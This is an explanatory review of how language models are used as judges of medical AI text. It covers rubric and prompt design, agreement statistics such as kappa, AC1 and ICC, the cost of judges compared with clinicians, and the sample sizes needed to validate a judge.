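# Language models as judges of medical AI output: how far their agreement with clinicians has been established

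## How a language model grades medical text, and how agreement with clinicians is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, instructed to grade a text or pick the better of two. Developers of medical AI use judges to evaluate the free text their systems write, such as answers to patients, summaries of records, letters and clinical notes. Clinicians' opinion remains the standard, but there are too few clinicians, and their time is too expensive, for them to read everything. Usually, clinicians and the judge grade the same sample, and researchers report how closely they agree. How useful that figure is depends on how the judge works and which measure of agreement the researchers chose.

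The Mayo Clinic's virtual assistant AIVA is a typical case. It uses approved teaching material to answer surgical patients' questions about fasting, medicines, symptoms and recovery. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) had two physicians independently classify 1,285 exchanges between AIVA and 112 patients. The physicians resolved disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. They used four classes: a good answer to a question within AIVA's remit, a faulty answer to such a question, a proper refusal of a question outside the remit, and a reply where AIVA should have declined. A judge running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same Google model that writes AIVA's answers, then classified the same exchanges and chose the physicians' class in 1,196 of them (93.1%).

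### Why exam questions and word overlap do not settle the matter

Multiple-choice questions need no judge because a program can check the answers. One item in MedHELM, a suite of 35 medical benchmarks (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), describes a six-year-old boy with parasite eggs in his stool and offers four drugs, and the program checks whether the model picked albendazole. In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 benchmarks and found that the leading models scored 84–90% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam, but 45–69% on benchmarks built around practical tasks. Those two ranges come from different tests with different scoring, and from models now more than a year old, so the gap does not measure how much worse models do in practice than on exams. They also cite a closer comparison, limited to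 diagnosis, in which accuracy fell from 82% on written case vignettes to 62.7% in dialogues with a patient.

The older automatic scores for free text, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. "Stop the blood thinner five days before surgery" and "Do not stop the blood thinner five days before surgery" share nearly every word, so they score as a close match despite giving opposite instructions. A correct answer in different words scores badly. BERTScore reduces this second problem by comparing numerical representations of the words in context, but it still measures similarity rather than truth. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a good summary of a long record may contain sentences that match no single passage in it. *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses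 for medical question-answering tasks* argues that BLEU and plain accuracy reveal little about whether an answer took account of the patient's other illnesses or how long the symptoms had lasted.

The measured advantage of judges over these scores is smaller than one might expect. On 56 texts that clinicians had also rated, Bedi and colleagues found that a panel of three LLM judges agreed with the clinicians at 0.47, where 1 would be perfect. BERTScore reached 0.44 and ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE, reached 0.36. On the 31 clinical notes among those texts, ROUGE-L agreed with the clinicians more closely than the judges did, though the uncertainty around all these figures is wide. An overlap score cannot grade a text for which nobody has written a reference, as is normally the case when a patient asks a chatbot something.

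### From rubric to verdict

Building a judge starts with defining the task, which means specifying the kind of text, its reader, and the decision that will depend on the grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, groups this step with the rubric, the written list of criteria, because the task determines what the criteria should be. Croxford and colleagues used a rubric that physicians had already tested by grading with it themselves, the PDSQI-9, which covers nine attributes of a summary of a patient's record. Eight of them, including accuracy, thoroughness, succinctness and organisation, get a score from 1 to 5, and the ninth, stigmatising language, gets a yes or no.

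The prompt turns the rubric into instructions for the model. In the Mayo study, it was a decision tree. The judge first had to decide whether the patient's question fell within AIVA's remit, then whether the answer was good (or, for a question outside the remit, whether AIVA had properly declined), and only then assign one of the four classes. The prompt also included rules for borderline cases, such as drains and emergency symptoms, and a few worked examples. Engineers call a prompt with examples few-shot and one without them zero-shot. Two physicians wrote 132 simulated questions to find the judge's errors, and the team revised the prompt, then kept it unchanged for the real patients' exchanges. Freezing the prompt matters because repeatedly adjusting it on the same texts used to measure agreement will inflate the agreement figure.

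A judge also needs something to check the text against. Croxford and colleagues gave theirs the patient's notes, the summary and the rubric, the same material the human raters had. Without the notes, a judge could assess whether a summary reads well but could not detect that the dose in it belongs to another drug. For questions with a known answer, the judge can use a reference answer instead. In Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues' *Who Judges the Judge?*, models decide whether two French medical answers mean the same thing. The Mayo judge received the passages that AIVA had retrieved, plus a separate store of approved guidance. Where neither covered the question, it could use the model's general knowledge, and the field for the supporting guideline stayed empty.

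The model returns a verdict in a fixed format that software can read, usually with a short reason. The Mayo judge returned a class, an assessment of the answer's quality, any safety concern and its severity, the supporting guideline and a level of confidence. The reasons help a physician audit a verdict, but they can be fluent and wrong. In an example from Croxford and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a summary the top score of 5 for synthesis, and its explanation cited how well the summary grouped medical themes. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, gave the same summary a 2. Its explanation was that the summary strung together loosely grouped statements without setting priorities for the emergency physician who would read it. The human raters' median score was also 2.

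The last step is to combine the judge's verdicts into a score, and the method used can change the result as much as the judge does. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, attaches 30 yes-or-no criteria to each case. The judge sees one criterion at a time and returns true or false, and an unreadable reply counts as false. The simple score is the share of criteria met. Zheng and colleagues prefer a score that stays at zero until an answer meets 10 criteria, about the number met by physicians' own written answers, and then rises in equal steps. An answer that meets 9 criteria scores 30% under the first method and 0% under the second, while one that meets 15 scores 50% and 29%. Across 11 leading models, the same verdicts produced plain averages from 39.6% to 52.1% and thresholded scores from 17.8% to 32.9%.

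### Three formats and two kinds of rubric

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three judging formats. In the pointwise format, the judge scores one text on one criterion, for instance how succinct a radiology summary is on a scale from 1 to 5. In the pairwise format, it reads two texts and picks one, for instance the better organised of two discharge summaries for the same patient; some designs allow a tie. In the pass-or-fail format, it reports whether a defined fault is present, for instance an error in a section of a letter to a cancer patient.

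A pointwise judge can be too generous or too strict, which can make an unfit system look fit or a fit one look unfit. Pairwise judging avoids having to define what a score of 4 means, but it yields only a ranking, so one of two poor texts still wins. It also requires many comparisons, since ten systems make 45 pairs for every question. A pass-or-fail judge comes closest to a safety check. Its misses can let harmful texts through, and its false alarms wear out the clinicians who have to review them. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 healthcare studies, of which 42 used pointwise scoring as their main method and 7 used pairwise comparison.

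Rubrics can be general or case-specific. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) applied a general rubric to answers for community health workers in Rwanda. Every answer gets a score from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information and understanding of the local context. They contrast this rubric with HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, where physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. A HealthBench criterion might require the answer to name a certain medicine and its dose, which the Rwandan rubric would cover only as part of the score for agreement with medical consensus.

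The case-specific form makes the judge's job much easier, because a physician has already decided what a good answer must contain and the model only has to look for it. The review *Artificial Authority* similarly concludes that judges come close to clinicians when the task depends on properties observable in the text. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) gives a small example from rare-disease care. Judges' scores tracked clinicians' scores to some extent on whether a text gave concrete ages and sequences of milestones, but hardly at all on whether it was complete, which a reader can judge only by knowing what should have been there.

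Physicians have to spend time writing criteria for every case. An answer can also meet every criterion on the list and still contain a dangerous sentence that the list's writer did not anticipate. *ClinConsensus* combines criteria common to many cases with criteria specific to one case, and gives all 30 criteria equal weight. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such a list does not reflect how severe an error is and cannot replace a safety audit. A general rubric covers harm in any form, but it leaves the clinical reasoning to the judge.

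### Juries

A jury combines the verdicts of several LLM judges, in the hope that their individual quirks cancel out. The MedHELM jury has three members from three companies. Each scores a text from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score is the unweighted average of the nine ratings. Williams and colleagues also tried weighted averages, choosing the weights that brought the combined score closest to the clinicians' scores. One of their juries gave 45% of the weight to Claude, 38% to Gemini, 16% to MedGemma, a medical model from Google, and none to the other two candidates. A fair test of such weights needs clinician ratings that were not used to choose them.

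When a jury gives yes-or-no verdicts, its agreement with clinicians can depend on how many votes an answer needs to pass. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges decided whether answers expressed an appropriate degree of uncertainty, and a clinician did the same for 50 of them. When two votes were enough to pass an answer, the jury passed 16 that the clinician had rejected, and its agreement with the clinician beyond chance was 0.30. When all four votes were required, the number of wrongly passed answers fell by about half and agreement rose to 0.56. One of the four judges, Grok, reached 0.55 alone.

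A jury of models does not always agree with clinicians better than its best member does. It did in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, where ten judges together matched the majority of seven physicians on whether key facts appeared in a summary better than any one of the ten. Discussion between judges can reduce agreement with clinicians. Croxford and colleagues had copies of o3-mini discuss a summary whose organisation clinicians had rated 3. The copies quickly agreed on a 5, while o3-mini working alone identified an event out of sequence and gave it a 3.

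### Four measures on one table

Suppose clinicians read 100 answers from a chatbot and find 90 acceptable and 10 unacceptable. A language model judge reads the same answers and flags 5 as unacceptable. The clinicians also found 4 of those 5 unacceptable.

| | Clinicians: acceptable | Clinicians: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes the answer | 89 | 6 | 95 |
| Judge flags the answer | 1 | 4 | 5 |
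| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

**Raw agreement** is the share of items that get the same label from both:

pₒ = (89 + 4) / 100 = 0.93

That looks excellent until one notices that a judge which passed every answer unread would score 0.90.

**Cohen's kappa** subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck if each handed out labels at random, in the proportions that each actually used:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

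Here pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The clinicians accept 90% of the answers and the judge accepts 95%, so by chance both would accept 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 of them and both would reject 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. That makes pₑ = 0.86, and κ = (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.50, which means the judge achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

**Gwet's AC1** has the same outer formula with a different idea of luck. For two labels,

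AC1 = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of the two raters' shares for one of the labels. The average share of acceptable answers is 0.925, so pₑ = 2 × 0.925 × 0.075 = 0.139 and AC1 = (0.93 − 0.139) / (1 − 0.139) = 0.92. When one label becomes rare, kappa's allowance for luck climbs towards 1 and Gwet's sinks towards 0. This is why the two part company on exactly the kind of data that medicine produces, with many adequate texts and a few bad ones.

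**Macro-F1** starts from the F1 score of each label, which combines how many of the judge's uses of that label are right (precision) with how many of the true cases it finds (recall):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 score for a label is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of times the judge used the label correctly, FP the number of times it used it wrongly, and FN the number of cases it missed. For "unacceptable" this gives (2 × 4) / (2 × 4 + 1 + 6) = 0.53, and for "acceptable" (2 × 89) / (2 × 89 + 6 + 1) = 0.96. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.75, so the 10 unacceptable answers count as much as the 90 acceptable ones.

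The judge caught 4 of the 10 unacceptable answers, a recall of 40%, though ten answers allow only a rough estimate. This is what a hospital would most want to know, and none of the four numbers shows it. The next table compares this judge with one that passes everything and with the Mayo judge, after merging the four Mayo classes into correct and incorrect. Collaco and colleagues report the raw agreement and the kappa; AC1 and macro-F1 are calculated from their counts.

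| | The judge above | A judge that passes everything | Collaco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 93% | 90% | 93.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Bad answers caught | 40% | 0% | 90% |

The Mayo judge and the invented one have almost the same raw agreement, but the Mayo judge finds nine in ten bad answers while the invented one misses most of them. Kappa is higher for the Mayo judge because 28% of AIVA's replies were incorrect, so much less agreement would be expected by chance. AC1 wrongly ranks the invented judge higher, and it gives the Mayo judge about the same score as a judge that never flags anything.

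Pakull and colleagues chose AC1, and its weighted relative AC2, because some of their labels were very rare, especially stigmatising language, and kappa can be low for rare labels even when raters agree on most texts. If two clinicians each flag 2 texts out of 100, but not the same ones, they agree on 96 texts and their AC1 is 0.96. Yet their kappa is slightly below zero, which means they agreed slightly less than expected by chance. Which measure is fairer depends on what the labels are for. AC1 better describes whether the raters see most texts alike, while kappa is a better guide to whether either of them can be relied on to find the bad text, which recall measures directly. These aims conflicted in the audit by Pakull and colleagues, where the judge that found the largest share of clinically serious errors in patients' letters, 90%, had the lowest AC1 of all the configurations, 0.52,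 because it also raised many false alarms.

On a commonly used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and anything above 0.80 is almost perfect, so the agreement of the judge in the first table is moderate or almost perfect depending on the formula. An overall figure can also be high even if the judge never uses one of the labels. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a test of whether chatbots give in to pressure from simulated emergency patients, the kappas between a three-judge jury and two physicians were 0.96 and 0.94 on whether the chatbot gave in. The physicians gave 5% and 11% of the 95 conversations a separate label for avoiding the issue, which the jury never used.

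### Scores on a scale, and the lenient judge

With scores from 1 to 5, exact agreement is too blunt a measure because it treats a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa and AC2 instead penalize a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap carries four times the penalty of a one-point gap. Other studies count near misses as agreement. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) counts scores within one point of each other, and *MedCaseAgent* (2026) counts scores within two and also reports a weighted kappa. These agreement rates need to be compared with chance. Two people picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would land within one point of each other 52% of the time, and more often if they both avoided the low scores, as raters of decent text tend to.

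Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the clinicians'. Rank correlations, such as Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau-b, use only the order in which the scores rank the texts. They range from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order, with 0 meaning no relation. Tau-b adjusts for ties, which are common on a five-point scale.

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be perfect even when the judge is too lenient. If clinicians score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is 1 and agreement within one point is 100%. Yet the judge never gives the same score as the clinicians. If a hospital released every answer that scored at least 3, it would release two of the four using the clinicians' scores and three using the judge's.

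Whether the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) detects this depends on the version. The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts, rather than from differences between the raters or random scatter. The absolute-agreement version, which *MedCaseAgent* uses, treats a constant gap between raters as disagreement and gives 0.77 for the four answers above. The consistency version ignores the gap and gives 1. For MedHELM, Bedi and colleagues first rescale each rater's scores to the same average and spread, which removes any leniency before the ICC is calculated. They also report the ICC for an average of two raters, which is always higher than the ICC for a single rater when agreement is positive but imperfect. Their 0.47 corresponds to about 0.31 in the single-rater form. It is not directly comparable with the ICC of 0.818 that Croxford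 and colleagues report, which is based on medians of seven human raters and seven runs of the judge. Even on one set of ratings, the result depends on the statistic used. For the same judge, Croxford and colleagues report an AC2 of 0.826 but a Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, of 0.677.

A language model can grade much more leniently than clinicians do. In the audit by Pakull and colleagues, one of the better judges, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored summaries of clinical reports 1.31 points higher than the clinicians did for succinctness, on a five-point scale, and its scores were too high for nearly every summary. Williams and colleagues report the direction of a judge's disagreement with clinicians. They call a judge lenient on a criterion if there is a 95% probability that its expected score is more than 0.2 points above the clinicians', and harsh if there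 is the same probability that it is more than 0.2 points below.

Whether a constant bias does harm depends on the use. A developer who wants to know which of two versions of a chatbot is better can still use a judge that adds a point to every score. But the bias may vary between systems. Belmadani and colleagues found that verdicts on French medical answers depended on which model had written them, and a judge that scores one system too high and another too low can get the ranking wrong as well.

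Clinicians also disagree with each other, so most studies compare a judge's agreement with clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with each other. In *PatientAgentBench*, the jury came within one point of a clinician for 79–93% of scores, depending on the criterion, and two clinicians came within one point of each other for 63–93%. The comparison is sensible but slightly favours the jury, because the combined score of several judges varies less than one person's score. It also requires at least two clinicians to grade the same texts, which at least doubles the clinician time per text.

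## What clinician annotation costs, and what a judge saves

Clinicians' pay for grading AI output differs about twentyfold between published sources. For *CQA-EVAL* (2025), Bologna, Pan and colleagues hired six physicians through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, at $25 an hour. *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for oncologists. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* uses $284 an hour for radiologists, which is median US pay of $568,327 a year divided by 2,000 hours. In job adverts tracked by AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, median pay for medicine and nursing roles in early December 2026 ranged from $37 an hour on one platform to $180 on another.

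The low rates come with a risk that annotators are less qualified than they claim. Bologna and colleagues checked their physicians' credentials and ran two pilot rounds but still could not rule out that some credentials were outdated, overstated or false.

### Fees and hours per text

Grading time depends mostly on how much the clinician has to read. The physicians from Upwork took 239 seconds on average to grade a short answer to a patient's question, at a cost of about $1.66. Grading up to six of its sentences one at a time took them 460 seconds, or $3.19. Physicians took about 600 seconds to grade each of the patient-record summaries that Croxford and colleagues studied. At the radiologists' rate, each physician's grade of one summary would cost $47. Some projects pay per item instead. *ProMedical* (2026) reports $4 per item for a panel of ten licensed physicians with at least five years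 of practice, and a third, senior physician had to step in whenever two of them disagreed.

The most detailed cost figures come from Rwanda, where Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected questions from community health workers and had models and local clinicians answer them. Nurses received $0.48 per question for screening, and linguists $1.13 for review. General practitioners earned $5.43 per written answer, and senior nurses $3.80. Six doctors with at least three years' experience, recruited by a district hospital's director of clinical services, graded the answers and earned about $9.17 per question–answer pair.

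It is not quite clear whether the $9.17 fee covered one answer or all six that the doctors graded for each question, five from models and one from a clinician. Williams and colleagues, who used the same ratings, give it as the fee per answer. If it covered all six, grading one answer cost about $1.53. That would fit the other fees better, since it would be odd to pay a doctor more for grading an answer than for writing one. Either way, two doctors graded every answer and a third chaired the discussion of their disagreements, so the clinician reference cost at least twice the single fee.

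In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 80 HealthBench cases to the Japanese health system and paid their physicians about 860,000 yen in total, or about 11,000 yen per case. They planned an hour of physician time for each case: 30 minutes for one specialist to revise the conversation and its criteria, and 15 minutes each for two other physicians to review the result and grade one AI answer against it.

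Graders are also harder to recruit for specialist work. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, estimate that one model's answers to 40 invented cases about vascular devices can fill 400 to 500 pages, so four models produce 1,600 to 2,000. Grading them requires expertise in peripheral vascular surgery, interventional cardiology and neuroendovascular medicine. At two minutes a page, reading them all once would take 53 to 67 hours and cost $15,000 to $19,000 at the radiologists' rate. That assumes one person is qualified in all three fields and has the time, but the work would probably need three people.

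### What a judge costs

The judge that Croxford and colleagues preferred, o3-mini, took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per summary, while physicians took ten minutes. However, their agreement figure is based on seven runs per summary, which cost about 35 cents. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, GPT-4o graded an answer for about 0.2 cents and GPT-4 for 0.8 cents, both in under two seconds. Open models on local computers had no usage fee but were slow, and one took over 200 seconds per answer. A hospital may accept the delay to keep patient data on its own machines.

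In Rwanda, the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.1, cost $0.118 per answer in English and $0.122 in Kinyarwanda, which models process less efficiently. Williams and colleagues conclude that it was 75 times cheaper than a doctor, but it matched the doctors on only four of the 11 criteria. If the doctors' fee covered six answers, the judge was about 13 times cheaper.

Rubrics with many criteria cost more to apply, because the judge may need one call per criterion. Hisada and colleagues tested commercial judges that cost between $0.0008 and $0.006 per criterion, so a case with 13 criteria costs between 1 and 8 cents. The most expensive judge cost seven times as much as the cheapest but agreed with the physicians about equally well. The researchers chose a free model, Qwen3.8-27B, which gave about 6,500 verdicts an hour on a single graphics processor. Their main comparison of 18 models required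 110,808 verdicts, or about 17 hours at that speed.

The saving is smaller when the human annotator is not a doctor. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, research assistants paid $15 to $20 an hour read hospital notes to identify patients who had come from a care home. Their work cost $0.63 to $0.83 per note, compared with $0.03 for the language model. The task involved finding a fact rather than judging quality, but the comparison shows how much of the usual cost ratio comes from doctors' pay.

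### Why proponents expect the grading never to end

Proponents of judges emphasize the volume of grading even more than the price of a single grade. Williams and colleagues point out that a language model's output is partly random, so a model that answers a question safely once may not do so the next time. Testing before launch is therefore not enough, and somebody has to keep checking for as long as the system runs.

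The system also keeps changing. Canvas Medical, a US company, sells Hyperscribe, which turns a recorded consultation into entries in the patient's chart. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), written by the company's staff and clinicians it paid, describes tests of seven versions, each on 823 cases with ten notes per case, or 8,230 notes per version. Even at five minutes a note, one clinician would need almost 700 hours to read the notes for each version. A companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), puts the cost of generating and scoring the notes automatically at about $3,600 per version.

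Their results also suggest why each version needs a new test. Three rounds of work on prompts and structure left the median score at about 84%, but it rose to 95% when the company switched to newer underlying models. If a supplier's update can improve the notes that much, another could presumably make them worse, and the developer would not know without grading again.

Rutunda and colleagues estimate these costs for Rwanda, which has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, there would be about 14 million answers a year, and having people check them would cost over $13 million even at a tenth of the doctors' fee. Checking them would cost about $1.8 million at the price of the most expensive judge, and about $33,000 at GPT-4o's price in the rare-disease study.

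This arithmetic assumes that somebody has to grade every answer. A random sample is enough to estimate how often a system goes wrong, and it need not grow with the number of answers. About 450 answers are enough to estimate a fault rate of 5% to within two percentage points, whether the system gave 5,000 answers or 14 million. So the scaling argument is weaker for tracking average quality than its proponents suggest, although every new version, language or patient group needs another sample. The argument is much stronger for catching individual bad answers, since a sample leaves nearly all bad answers unread. Collaco and colleagues propose using their judge to screen large numbers of conversations and pass the uncertain or risky ones to a clinician, not to replace physicians.

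### What the price per grade leaves out

The price of a judge's verdict excludes the cost of the rubric. For Hyperscribe, 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months on case-specific rubrics. Shah and colleagues assume a rate of $100 an hour, which values the clinicians' time at $91,900. All the computing for the seven versions cost $25,334. They calculate a cost of $29.50 per accepted clinician rubric, compared with $0.02 for one written by a language model.

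Even the $29.50 figure is low, because it divides the cost of the hours by all 3,108 accepted rubrics. The published comparison used only 1,646 of them, which works out at about $56 each. Clinicians' rubrics also had to pass a validity test that nobody applied to the model-written ones. Using the rubric, the judge had to score that clinician's favourite note above the worst one in all three runs, and nearly half of the clinicians' attempts failed.

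Building the clinician reference costs money too. Hisada and colleagues needed physicians' verdicts on 997 criteria before they could choose between their candidate judges. The two physicians on each case disagreed about a quarter of the time. A group that included the physicians among the authors settled those disagreements, and the 80 paid hours do not cover that work.

If a supplier replaces the model behind the judge, the team can reuse the old clinician ratings and have the new judge grade the same texts for a few dollars. But clinicians have to grade new texts if the system under test changes.

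A judge's mistakes also cost money, and the radiology study estimates the cost of false alarms. A radiologist has to read every flagged report, whether or not the flag is correct, which costs between $2.37 and $9.48 at 30 to 120 seconds each. But the calculation assumes that all the systems it compares find the same number of real errors, so it leaves out the cost of missed errors.

### A budget for 5,000 outputs

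Suppose a developer wants grades for 5,000 chatbot answers. A clinician takes four minutes per answer, about as long as the physicians from Upwork took, and costs $100 an hour, the rate Shah and colleagues assume. The judge costs 5 cents per answer.

- Three clinicians grade everything: 5,000 × 3 × 4 minutes = 1,000 hours, or $100,000.
- The judge grades everything alone: 5,000 × $0.05 = $250.
- The judge grades everything and three clinicians check 300 answers: 300 × 3 × 4 minutes = 60 hours, or $6,000, plus $250 for the judge.

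The table repeats the sum for the Upwork and radiologist rates.

| | Clinician hours | At $25 an hour | At $100 an hour | At $284 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clinicians | 1,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 | $284,000 |
| Judge alone | 0 | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| Judge and 300-item check | 60 | $1,750 | $6,250 | $17,290 |

For long texts that take ten minutes each, the hours rise to 2,500 and 150. At $100 an hour, clinicians account for 96% of the third option's cost, so a cheaper judge would save almost nothing. Using one clinician instead of three would save $4,000.

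Writing rubrics can cost more than a judge saves. One general rubric for all 5,000 answers might take a few days to write. But if every answer responds to a different question and clinicians write a rubric for each at $29.50, the rubrics alone cost $147,500, more than having three clinicians grade every answer by hand. Case-specific rubrics pay off when many answers share a case. If ten systems answer the same 500 questions, the rubrics cost $14,750 and can be reused for the next ten systems at no extra cost.

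A developer who releases a new version every month and repeats the 300-item check each time spends $75,000 a year, far less than the $1.2 million for full clinician grading. If the judge also flags one answer in ten for a clinician to read, the reading adds 33 hours, or about $3,300, per version.

The largest unknown is how much harm the judge would miss. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 answers are harmful and three clinicians would find them all, an assumption that favors the clinicians. A judge that catches 90% of them misses 10. Using the judge with its 300-item check instead of full grading saves $93,750, or $9,375 for each harmful answer missed. If the judge catches only 40%, the saving is about $1,560 per missed answer, and a single injured patient could cost far more than that. The 300-item check would contain only about six of the harmful answers, so the developer could estimate only roughly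 how many the judge misses.

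## What a small panel of clinicians can establish

When clinicians check a judge on a small sample of texts, the sample contains few bad ones, so any estimate of the share of bad texts that the judge catches is uncertain. Clinicians also disagree with each other, so even a perfect judge would disagree with some of them. Having clinicians read more texts reduces the uncertainty from sampling but not the disagreement.

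### How many bad answers a check needs

In the invented example of 100 chatbot answers, the judge caught 4 of the 10 that clinicians found unacceptable. The 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate, calculated by Wilson's method, a standard choice for small samples, runs from about 17% to 69%, so the judge could be missing anywhere from just under a third to about five-sixths of unacceptable answers.

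Other figures from the same 100 answers are much more precise. Raw agreement was 93% (interval 86% to 97%), and the judge raised 1 false alarm on 90 good answers (interval almost zero to 6%). So a sample can be large enough to show how the judge handles ordinary answers but far too small to show how it handles bad ones.

The number of bad answers needed for a given precision is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

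where p is the catch rate and d is the acceptable error in either direction. For a rate near 40% and an error of ten points, n = 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01 = 92. If one answer in ten is bad, clinicians have to read about 920 answers to find 92 bad ones. Three clinicians who each spend ten minutes on an answer would need 460 hours, or $46,000 at the $100 an hour assumed in the budget above. Narrowing the error to five points would take about 3,700 answers and more than 1,800 hours.

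Rarer faults make this worse. In that budget only 2% of the 5,000 answers were harmful, so clinicians would have to read 4,600 of them to find 92 harmful ones. That is nearly the whole set, so using the judge would save them almost no grading.

Testing a better judge takes a smaller sample. For a catch rate near 90%, about 35 bad answers give the same ten-point precision. A perfect score on only a few answers is weak evidence, because a judge with a true catch rate of 74% would still catch ten out of ten about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate below 90% with 95% confidence, the judge would have to catch 29 out of 29, and to rule out a rate below 95%, 59 out of 59. Statistical methods that combine a few expert ratings with many of the judge's verdicts can narrow some of these intervals, but they still require someone to find the bad answers.

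*A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) describes a real case very close to the invented one. Its system uses language models to summarize medical texts and then check the summaries for false statements. Four annotators reviewed 100 summaries of patients' questions and found false statements in 10. The automatic check judged 93 of the 100 correctly and raised no false alarms.

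The paper gives the check's sensitivity as 65%, which is the average of its rates for false and for sound summaries. Since the check passed every sound summary, it must have caught 30% of the false ones, or 3 of 10 (interval 11% to 60%). The paper's other figures fit only that count. On 50 summaries of dialogues, the check caught two of the three false ones.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "as good as a clinician"

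To show that a judge is as good as a clinician, researchers sometimes report finding no significant difference between the two. A small study is likely to produce that result whether or not a difference exists.

If another clinician read the ten bad answers and caught seven, the judge's four and three more, this large difference would not be statistically significant. If the two were equally good and disagreed on three answers, one of them would still catch all three a quarter of the time. With only five bad answers, the usual test could not find a significant difference even if the clinician caught all five and the judge none, because chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in sixteen, and the threshold for significance is usually one in twenty.

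To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference that would still be too small to matter, called the equivalence margin, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. Suppose the margin is ten percentage points and the judge's catch rate is two points below the clinician's. If the interval around that difference runs from seven points below to three above, the two are equivalent by that standard. If it runs from 30 points below to 26 above, the difference is again not significant, but equivalence has not been shown, because the judge could be far worse.

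An equivalence test checks that the judge is neither much worse nor much better than human raters. A non-inferiority test checks only that it is not much worse. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, argue that non-inferiority is the right standard for replacing human raters. It makes little sense to fail a judge for being more reliable than a typical rater, as an equivalence test would. A judge is also so much cheaper that people may accept one that is slightly worse.

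Either way, researchers need a large sample. Suppose the judge and the comparison clinician each catch 85% of bad answers, and their misses are unrelated. To have an 80% chance of showing that the judge is at most ten points worse, researchers need about 158 bad answers. If one answer in ten is bad, that means reading 1,580 answers, which would take 790 hours for three clinicians, not counting the comparison clinician's time. For a margin of five points, they need about 630 bad answers.

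The result depends heavily on who sets the margin and how. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) bases the margin on how much agreement varies between groups of human annotators, on the grounds that people already tolerate that much variation. Omar and colleagues base it on how much the humans disagree. They take at least three human ratings of each text, replace one with the judge's, and compare agreement in this mixed panel with that in the all-human panel. They repeat this on many random redraws of the texts and ratings. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by up to a tenth of its all-human level. If the humans agree at 0.60, the mixed panel's agreement has to stay above about 0.56 in 95% of the redraws.

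*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes an older procedure, which leaves out each human rater in turn and tests whether the judge is a reliable substitute for that person. The judge must pass this comparison for at least half of the raters. The procedure requires the same people to rate every item, which is not the case in 11 of the 20 data sets used by Omar and colleagues. Their own test does not have this requirement. Across all 20 data sets, which cover text, images, audio and video, 18 models passed it in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. The number rose to 95 when each model could use the best of five ways of prompting. Judges that passed with 300 items often also passed with about 100.

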